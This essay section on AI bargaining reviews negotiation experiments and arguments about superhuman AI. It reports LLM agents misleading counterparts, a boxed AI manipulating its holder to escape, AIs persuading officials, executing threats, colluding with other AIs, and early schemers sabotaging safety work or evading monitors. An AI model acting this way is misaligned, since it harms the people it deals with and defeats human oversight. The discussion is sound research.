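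Informed agents made slightly less demanding opening offers than they did when both sides knew everything, and then conceded more. By the end, informed sellers were asking for 13 percent less of the surplus, and informed buyers for 21 percent less.

The informed agents tried to mislead the other side. In one trial, a seller that would have taken $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". Another language model rated the informed agents' honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Their misleading messages didn't get them a better price. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, uninformed buyers lost about half their advantage and uninformed sellers kept most of theirs, so the uninformed side's advantage comes largely from the offers.

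### Schelling's effect or weak bargaining?

Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the uninformed agents' ignorance to a commitment, and cite Schelling's remark that weakness in bargaining is often strength. The better-informed side does give way, like the house seller in Schelling's example. But that seller gives way because the buyer can't raise his offer, whereas the uninformed buyers conceded about 65 percent of the surplus between their first and last offers, and the uninformed sellers about 83 percent. An opponent that knew their limits therefore had good reason to wait for further concessions.

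The rules also meant that a greedy opening carried almost no risk, because an agent had six rounds and could start with an impossible price and correct it later. In an ultimatum game, where the opening is the only offer, an uninformed agent making the same opening would have lost the deal about two thirds of the time. Preliminary runs with alternating offers gave similar results, but they also allowed several rounds.

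Training also provides evidence that untrained models bargain weakly. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as large a share of the surplus as possible. They trained one version as a buyer that knew the seller's limit, facing an untrained copy of the same model. The average price moved in the buyer's favour by about 45 percent of the surplus. The trained buyer also got better prices when it didn't know the seller's limit, but when the seller knew the buyer's limit, the improvement was only 13 to 19 percent of the surplus. So some of the improvement came from bargaining harder in general, and some probably came from using its knowledge of the seller's limit.

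This shows that an informed agent can get much more out of an uninformed one than the off-the-shelf models did. It isn't a clean reversal of the original result, because the untrained Qwen3-8B never showed the uninformed side's advantage. A better test would pit an informed agent against a scripted opponent that never concedes, and then against one that opens with a greedy demand and then concedes. If the agent conceded equally to both, it would be bargaining badly. Miceli-Barone and colleagues leave scripted opponents for later work.

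Training a seller that knew the buyer's limit raised the price by 35 or 47 percent of the surplus, depending on the training method. With the harsher method, the average price was slightly above what the good was worth to the buyer, so the untrained buyer lost money on average by trading. The trained sellers also closed fewer deals, by 13 and 28 percentage points. Their honesty ratings fell, although the training rewarded only profit and never deception.

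When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a model to bargain against itself as both buyer and seller, it became aggressive in a way that favoured sellers. In trials where only one side knew the other's limit, the two sides lost up to 14 percent of the surplus. Training an agent on profit may therefore make it bargain harder but also miss more deals, as Kokotajlo's agents do when they rush to commit.

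### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent might also fail to profit from information because it hasn't understood it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this by reading the reasoning that agents wrote while bargaining over a car. The contract had ten terms, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. An informed agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, so in principle it could give up terms it didn't care about in return for terms it did.

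The next table gives average scores for the model Qwen3-235B over 100 trials per row. A side scores 0 if its result is no better than walking away, and 1 if it gets its best possible contract.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
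| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller showed no sign of gaining, and its small loss could be due to chance. Telling the buyer what the seller wanted made almost no difference to either side.

The agents had understood the information. By halfway through the talks, informed buyers were right about more than 70 percent of the priorities they attributed to the seller. But sellers mostly used their knowledge to please the buyer. When a seller gave up the car model or interior it preferred, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way instead. The price depended much more on the first figure anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about money.

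Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. When both knew each other's priorities, the share of talks that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent, and the deals were no more efficient. Each proposed trade made sense on its own, but the agents didn't follow up one trade with the next.

One possible cause is the training that makes models agreeable assistants. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 ultimatum games of up to five rounds between models told to be greedy, fair or selfless. The greedy agents nearly always chose greedy strategies, but their results fell short of what a greedy person would be expected to get. Yadav and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may keep models from extreme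 play. They didn't test this, and the models they used, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

However, Cosentino and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Deng and others in which language models exploited private information when bargaining over price alone. There is also no clear trend in the uninformed side's advantage. In the experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, GPT-5.5 gave uninformed buyers a smaller advantage than GPT-5.2 did, and uninformed sellers a larger one. None of these bargaining tests used the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

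### Agents that bargain for people

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its models trade real belongings on behalf of 69 employees (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). The model Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and bargained without human help. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

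Anthropic also ran three copies of the market. In two of the four markets, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

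The people with the weaker agent didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. People who can't tell they are getting worse terms have no reason to bargain harder or change agents.

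An Opus agent had no special information about the other side, so the price gap reflects bargaining skill rather than the value of a forecast. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) similarly found that people with weaker agents lost money to those with stronger ones in simulated consumer markets. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that some agents in that study also went over their user's budget, and others failed to reach deals that would have suited both sides.

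A stronger model doesn't always get the larger share. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models over a supply contract in which only the buyer knew how much demand there was. When the same model played both sides, the informed buyer's average share of the surplus was 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. The same informational advantage can therefore go with less or more than half of the surplus, depending on who made the model. These figures don't show how much the information was worth, because the buyer was always the informed side.

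Alibaba's strongest model was the worst seller against other companies' models and kept only 27 percent. Capability mattered more for avoiding mistakes. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

The division depended most on how patient each agent was instructed to be, which both sides knew. This accounted for 90 percent of the variation that Liang and Xu's design could explain. An owner in a hurry can still instruct an agent to be patient, much as Schelling's company could send an agent with no authority to pay more.

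Studies disagree about how much instructions matter. Anthropic found that telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, after adjusting for the higher prices asked by the employees who gave that instruction. But Liang and Xu cite a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which the strategy written into the prompt was a major factor in the results. Telling an agent to "negotiate hard" may have less effect than giving it a detailed strategy or telling it how much is lost through delay.

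### Agents that bargain with people

AI bargainers seem to give in to people fairly easily. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reviews studies in which people exploited models by simply persisting or by writing manipulative messages. It also reports that models tend to concede where a person would hold out.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and programs that calculate the odds and maximise their expected gain in the same trading game. The programs often rejected offers, people made concessions out of a sense of fairness, and language models accepted most of what they were offered. The total gains could still look similar, so a test that measures only totals can miss an agent that gives too much away.

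Liang and Xu describe an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which human retailers bargained with AI suppliers. The suppliers behaved much as people do in that role, but their behaviour was stable only after someone told them the lowest profit to accept. An agent without a firm limit of its own has little to commit to. There may also be no fixed limit for its opponent to discover, and the opponent may do better by continuing to push.

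### What offers give away

Even an agent with a firm limit may reveal it. In the bargaining experiments in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers run by three small OpenAI models often disclosed early on the lowest price they would accept, against their instructions.

An agent that never states its limit can still reveal it through its offers. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, gives the example of Alice, whose agent is buying health insurance with a secret budget of $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase is 40 percent of the first. If the increases keep shrinking at that rate, the offers will level off at about $3,017, so the insurer can make a good guess at her budget.

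Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations by agents with budgets from $2,000 to $8,000, and trained three standard kinds of prediction program to infer the budget from the offers. The programs got within about $300 of the budget in 82 to 83 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for a program that always guessed the middle of the range.

Rani then added random amounts to the offers, mostly in the early rounds, and accuracy fell to between 33 and 40 percent. A program that adapted to the noise was only 34 percent accurate. But the share of talks that ended in agreement fell from 97 to 90 percent, and the talks took about 1.4 times as long.

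These simulated agents were unusually easy to predict, because without the noise their offers followed a formula that reached the exact budget in the last round. The prediction programs also never used their estimates to set a price, so the simulation doesn't show whether hiding a limit gets an agent better terms. Rani measures success by dividing the final price by the agent's limit. Adding the noise raised this ratio slightly, from 0.89 to 0.91, which for a buyer like Alice would mean paying a little more.

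A real opponent could also make offers designed to test an agent's limit, or combine what it learned from several negotiations with the same agent. Rani leaves the first for future work and warns that the second could defeat the noise. Another suggestion is for the agent to announce that it randomises, so the other side doesn't bother trying to infer its limit, but nobody has yet worked out whether that would help.

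### Predicting groups

A predictor who makes the only offer has to forecast the other side's limit from what she already knows about the person or from how people generally behave, because she won't see any offers from them that could reveal it.

AI is better at forecasting how people in general behave. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used records of earlier experiments to score players on traits, then gave these profiles to a language model to simulate games with new rules. One of the three kinds of game was three-way bargaining in which each player knew what the goods were worth to them but not to the others. In all three, simulations with profiles matched the spread of real results better than simulations without them.

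A single well-chosen trait worked about as well as a full profile. But profiles from one kind of game sometimes made predictions about another kind less accurate than predictions made without a profile. The people profiled were not the people who played the new games, so Na and colleagues tested forecasts of groups, not individuals.

Forecasts of groups can still be valuable, as when ZipRecruiter gained from setting a better single price. But a bargainer who wants to take everything above Ben's limit has to predict Ben individually.

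### Predicting one person

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate 1,052 American adults individually in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, answered long surveys and played five economic games with real money. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than the ones in the bargaining experiments.

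The interviews and surveys helped a good deal with predicting opinions. With them, the model correctly predicted 73 percent of people's answers to questions about politics, religion and similar subjects, compared with 60 percent when it had only basic facts such as age, gender and race. A realistic ceiling is 80 percent, because that is how often people repeated their own answers when asked again two weeks later.

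They didn't help with the games. On the study's scale, the model's average error was 0.27 with only the basic facts and 0.29 with everything. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21 on average. (None of the games was an ultimatum game, but they included splitting money with someone who couldn't refuse, and deciding whether to trust a partner.)

The simulated people also chose the most profitable option more consistently than the real ones. If simulated responders in an ultimatum game did the same, a proposer who relied on them would expect real people to accept offers that they would actually refuse. She would then offer too little and lose deals.

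Tests with other kinds of choice have also been disappointing. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI copies of particular people correctly predicted those people's consumer choices less than 60 percent of the time.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 people in hundreds of experiments. Telling a model a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire results barely changed how well it predicted that person's responses. The transcripts already contained the person's earlier responses in the same session, so a description may have had little to add.

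Binz and colleagues also found that training a raw language model to be a useful assistant makes it worse at predicting people. Raw models have become better predictors with each generation, but the gap between them and the assistants built from them has grown. Training may have this effect partly because it teaches assistants to give correct answers, while people make mistakes. The best AI assistant for negotiating a deal may therefore not be the best at predicting the person on the other side.

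### Models trained to predict people

Further training can also make a model better at predicting people. Centaur, a language model first released in 2024, was trained on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychological tasks. Pirolli (2025) reports in *Not Even Wrong* that it predicted people's behaviour better than the best models built for each task, but objects that it doesn't explain how people think. A bargainer who only wants to know the lowest offer the other side would accept wouldn't need that explanation, as long as the predictions held up in new situations.

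Results are mixed on how well Centaur predicts people in unfamiliar tasks. Binz and colleagues found that its training made it a better predictor even in tasks it hadn't seen. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on an unfamiliar card-sorting task in which the rule keeps changing, and a simple model built for that task predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

Newer models need less computing power for similar accuracy. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) compares Centaur with several smaller, similarly trained models. In a task about accepting possible losses, people chose between two options, so blind guessing gives each a probability of 50 percent. A model a fifth of Centaur's size typically gave the option the person chose a probability of about 61 percent, and Centaur gave it 60 percent. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict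 Human Behaviour* (2026) describes another new model, Chiron, which was trained on over a million individual decisions in 25 areas.

A company could use a small model trained on people's choices to predict the most a customer would pay, and a separate model trained to maximize profit to make the offer, so it doesn't need one model that can do both.

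## What changes when the predictor is a superhuman AI?

Today's AI systems are poor at predicting individuals, and they often give in. A superhuman AI might have neither weakness. If Ben divides $10 with an AI that makes the only offer and models him far better than he models it, the AI can foresee the least he would take. It can also foresee what he will resolve to do when he learns that it is predicting him, and whether he will follow through.

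### Bluffs and real constraints

Suppose 100 people in Ben's position vow to refuse anything under $5, but only 40 of them mean it and the other 60 would take $2. A proposer that couldn't tell them apart would keep an average of $4.80 by offering everyone $2 and $5 by offering everyone $5, so it would offer $5. The 60 bluffers would get $5 because the other 40 meant it. An AI that can tell them apart offers $5 to the 40 and $2 to the bluffers, which raises its average to $6.80. Each bluffer loses $3, and the 40 with a real constraint lose nothing.

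A real constraint even becomes easier to use. Schelling's house buyer had to make sure the seller knew about his bet, whereas this AI would find out by itself. But it would also see exactly how strong the constraint was, so Ben would lose the benefit people often get from a weak commitment when the other side can't be sure it is weak.

A model good enough to predict Ben's answer to any offer also lets the AI work out how best to word the offer. Suppose any one message has a one in a thousand chance of getting Ben to take $2. If the AI tries 10,000 quite different messages on its model of him, it can expect about ten to work, and it sends him one of those. Ben could protect himself by arranging to see only the amount offered, much as Schelling's parachutist gained from being unable to hear.

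The AI researcher Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2014 paper with the demand game, thinks a superintelligence would usually manipulate people instead of bargaining with them. In 2022 he considered a series of bargains that people might try to strike with one, such as releasing a confined AI in return for half the universe. His first answer was that the AI would hack or manipulate the person holding it, and he repeated this point several times.

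### Which commitments could an AI change?

When the stakes are high, people usually back up their willpower with contracts, agents who have limited authority, laws, and rules that require several people to approve a decision. An AI has to treat such an arrangement as fixed if nobody it can influence can change the arrangement in time.

| What binds people | What the AI has to take as fixed | What it could try to change |
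|---|---|---|
| A contract with a penalty | A court will enforce it even if the signer regrets it | The other party might cancel it for a price |
| An agent with limited authority | The agent can't accept worse terms | The AI could go over the agent's head, or wait for new instructions |
| A law | Officials can't waive it because they hear a good argument | Legislators could repeal it |
| A rule that several people must approve | Winning over one person isn't enough | The AI could work on each of them, or on who gets appointed |

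Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, discuss the objection that law might have no effect on dealings between people and AIs. Some scholars think international law has little effect on dealings between states, because no one can force states to obey it. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI companies, police and judges all act under domestic law. A judge is unlikely to ignore a statute even if she can see that everyone would be better off under a different rule. An AI that persuaded her the other rule was better would therefore still have to persuade a legislature. That takes time, so the more patient an AI is, the less of the law it has to treat as fixed.

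Requiring several approvals helps less as the AI becomes more persuasive. If it has a 50 percent chance of persuading each of five officials, and they decide independently, it persuades all five about 3 percent of the time. If its chance with each is 95 percent, it persuades all five about 77 percent of the time. If the same argument works on all five, requiring five approvals is no safer than requiring one.

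Soares expects institutions to do worse than a determined individual. He thinks the decision to release a dangerous AI would fall to a bureaucratic process, which would approve it because a competitor was close behind. A rule that covers only one company is weak because the company loses by following it, so the rule would have to cover its competitors too.

Limits on authority that stop people from conceding too much often also restrict what they can offer. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that the people who have access to an AI can't commit the resources of future generations, and that today's voters may not want to.

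People could also send an AI to bargain for them. *Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AIs (AIs with some goals their developers didn't intend), suggests that each side send a trusted AI delegate into a sealed "negotiation box". The parties publish whatever the delegates agree on, then destroy the box and wipe the delegates' memories, so neither side learns the other's secrets. The opposing AI would face a delegate that might be much harder to manipulate than Ben. But people would have to know their delegate was loyal, and that may be no easier to check than the AI on the other side.

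### Threats and promises that people can't check

A predictor can win back the advantage by binding itself first, but only if the other side believes it has done so. Suppose the AI tells Ben before a demand game that it has rewritten its code and will demand $9 whatever he does. He can't read the code. If he gives in, he gets $1. If he demands $9 and the AI was bluffing, it foresees his demand and takes $1. He should give in only if he is at least 89 percent sure that the AI has bound itself. The announcement is poor evidence, because an AI that hadn't bound itself would say the same thing.

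If the AI correctly predicts that Ben won't believe it, it has no reason to bind itself, since both would get nothing if it did. Its skill at prediction therefore makes a stand-off less likely. But the AI could make its commitment believable by doing something people can see, such as destroying equipment it would need to offer better terms. If it deals with millions of people, it could also carry out its threats against a few of them until the rest believed it.

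The AI's promises are also worth less because people can't check them. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the AI to a used-car dealer. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, so at a price of $8,000 the buyer should pay only if the car is more than 80 percent likely to work. But if the dealer can see that this buyer can't tell a working car from a broken one, he offers a broken one, even though he might be honest with a mechanic. The better an AI is at predicting what people will notice, the less they can infer from its having kept the promises they could check.

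The AI can lose from this too. In another of the page's examples, a laboratory and its AI both know that a reckless rival is two months from building a second AI that would destroy them both. Both would gain from a deal in which people let the first AI grow more powerful and it later shares what it controls. But even if the AI could bind itself, people couldn't distinguish a binding promise from a lie or an honest mistake. It could offer them tools for inspecting its mind, but they couldn't tell whether the tools worked. And a sincere promise from a young AI might not bind the superintelligence it becomes, just as few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four.

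### Would a superintelligence share with people?

Some people have hoped that decision theory would solve this problem. An agent that follows UDT or a similar theory can keep an agreement after it stops benefiting, because keeping the agreement was the best policy to have in advance. Such an AI might therefore reward people for releasing it, even once they had no power over it.

Soares mainly argued in 2022 that this hope rests on a misreading of the theory. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and a person who can decide whether to let it out of a box. The person thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it will give people half the universe. That is a quarter of the universe on average, which sounds better than what the next laboratory's AI would leave them, so the person lets it out. But the person would have let it out whether or not it was going to share, so the AI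 would give up half the universe by sharing and get nothing in return.

The same logic applies in Newcomb's problem, where people would do better to take both boxes if the predictor filled the opaque one regardless of their choice. In Soares's example, the person is in the predictor's position but can't predict the AI. He would have to foresee what it will do when it is far more intelligent than he is, and release it only if it will share. Soares suspects that anyone able to do that could build an AI that wanted to help people, so they wouldn't need the bargain.

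Critics answered that Soares had refuted the wrong claim, since few of them expected an AI to give people half the universe. They thought it might well spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on people, which could still be an enormous amount. Soares had also considered small shares. A single star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, so the AI would give people one if the chance that its release had depended on doing so were even slightly greater than 10⁻²⁴. He thinks a superintelligence could rule out even that chance by studying the people who released it. This would take about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide, which he doesn't consider much for a superintelligence.

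Other critics suggest a trade across parallel branches of history. If people build a safe AI in some branches, they could make paperclips there in return for paperclip-making AIs sparing people in other branches. Soares doesn't rule out that people might get something this way, but he objects that it would be charity from people in more successful branches, not a bargain between the AI and those who built it. He also doubts that people in the successful branches would have much to give. His critics reply that most people value the second half of a universe far less than the first, so those people could be generous. One critic also concedes that an AI willing to use a little of its resources on people might still kill huge numbers of them while taking control.

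Soares also rejects the idea of threatening the AI. An agent that gives in to threats invites more of them, so a well-designed agent ignores them. One reply was that the AI is implicitly threatening people too, and that it is hard to define which side's demand is the threat. Two updateless agents that each want the other to adapt have a similar dispute.

Soares's argument is strongest when people do their part first and have nothing left to offer, and weaker while the AI still needs something from them.

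### What people have without a deal

A fair split divides only the surplus, so what people end up with also depends on their outside option. The next table shows a deal in which people and an AI together produce 100 units of wealth.

| | People alone | AI alone | Surplus | People's total with an even split | People's total if the AI takes the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can manage without the AI | 60 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
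| People depend on the AI | 10 | 60 | 30 | 25 | 10 |

In this example, people who can manage without the AI end up with 60 even if it predicts their limit perfectly and takes the whole surplus. That is more than the 25 they would get if they depended on it and it treated them fairly, so keeping their outside option is worth more to them than anything they could win by bargaining well.

Competition between AIs would help people. If two AIs wanted the deal and each could make 60 alone, they would outbid each other until people got nearly 40, however little people could produce by themselves. If neither AI could make anything alone, people would get nearly the whole 100.

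But the AIs might make deals with each other instead. Soares warns that an AI may find it easier to bargain with the next AI than with people, and the If Anyone Builds It page argues that superintelligences could verify each other's promises by reading each other's minds. Competition can also be wasteful. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* describes AIs that compete on behalf of different people and hand over whatever surplus they produce, but there is no surplus if they use up everything fighting each other.

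Salib and Goldstein think people can use trade to make peace worthwhile for an AI. In their model, people and AIs get 3,000 each if neither side attacks the other and 1,000 each if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A treaty against attacking wouldn't help, because if either side broke it, nobody would be left to sue.

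One proposal is to give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue, so that humans and AIs can make many small deals that courts can enforce. For example, an AI might supply a cancer cure in return for computing power, and people could test the cure without reading the AI's mind. Suppose this trade is worth 100 a year to each side, and attacking a peaceful partner gains 2,000 at once. Peace is then worth more than attacking if the trade lasts longer than 20 years. Even so, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking, so trade makes peace stable only if each side trusts the other to prefer it.

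Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers and that is better than people at every job. If it is short of computer chips, it may still pay people to look after its machines so that it can use its chips to find primes. If it is short of energy, it has a reason to take the power supply and let people starve, because they use energy it needs.

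An AI's growing strength can undermine a deal even before people lose their outside option. People who expect to be weaker later have a reason to attack while they can, so the AI has a reason to doubt any promise that they won't. Salib and Goldstein think this especially weakens promises simply to treat AIs well, because people lose whatever the AI gains from such a promise.

### When it pays to be predictable

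The most practical proposals concern AIs that are too weak to take over. Redwood Research's 2025 paper *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny and two colleagues, considers AIs that secretly work against their developers but have less than a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI has a poor outside option because it expects to be replaced by more capable successors that may not share its goals. Developers could pay it to reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging their safety research and point out security flaws.

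The main obstacle is that the AI may not believe it will be paid. Say it would cooperate for a guaranteed $10 million, and its developers would pay up to $15 million. If it thinks they are only 50 percent likely to pay, they would have to promise $20 million, which is above their limit, so there is no deal. If it thinks they are 80 percent likely to pay, $12.5 million is enough. Developers could promise more to make up for the doubt, but Redwood Research notes that an implausibly large offer is harder to believe.

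Here people gain from being easy to predict. If the AI could foresee with certainty that they would pay, $10 million would be enough. An AI that can tell Ben is bluffing can also tell when a promise is honest. The same AI might foresee that its developers would pay up to $15 million and hold out for the full amount, but they could resist more easily if another AI would do the work for less.

AIs currently have good reasons to doubt what people tell them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that people routinely lie to AIs when testing them, and that developers control much of what an AI sees and believes. The draft builds on Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, in which Lukas Finnveden discusses policies that state when a company will be honest with its AIs. Finnveden adds that moral reasons for keeping a promise can make it more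 credible, because those reasons still apply when breaking the promise would be profitable.

Redwood Research suggests that a company back its policy by paying the money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, so that the AI doesn't have to trust the company. The foundation could release part of the money as soon as people had confirmed some of the AI's work, and hold the rest until they had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI would also have to believe that the foundation existed. It might reason that faking all the evidence would cost more than paying, but this argument gets less convincing as researchers get better at planting false beliefs in AIs.

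The If Anyone Builds It page opposes deals that a superintelligence would have to honour, but it says people should keep any promise they make to an AI. It criticises users who promised ChatGPT $2,000 for a better answer and never meant to pay. It also accepts that weaker AIs may keep their word.

*A taxonomy of barriers* recommends buying things that people can check immediately, such as a demonstration that the AI can evade its monitors. A promise never to seize power is worth much less, because people may not find out that it was false until it is too late. There may also be little time for such deals. If AI capabilities jump, developers could go straight from an AI they can control without paying it to one that wouldn't accept anything they could credibly offer.
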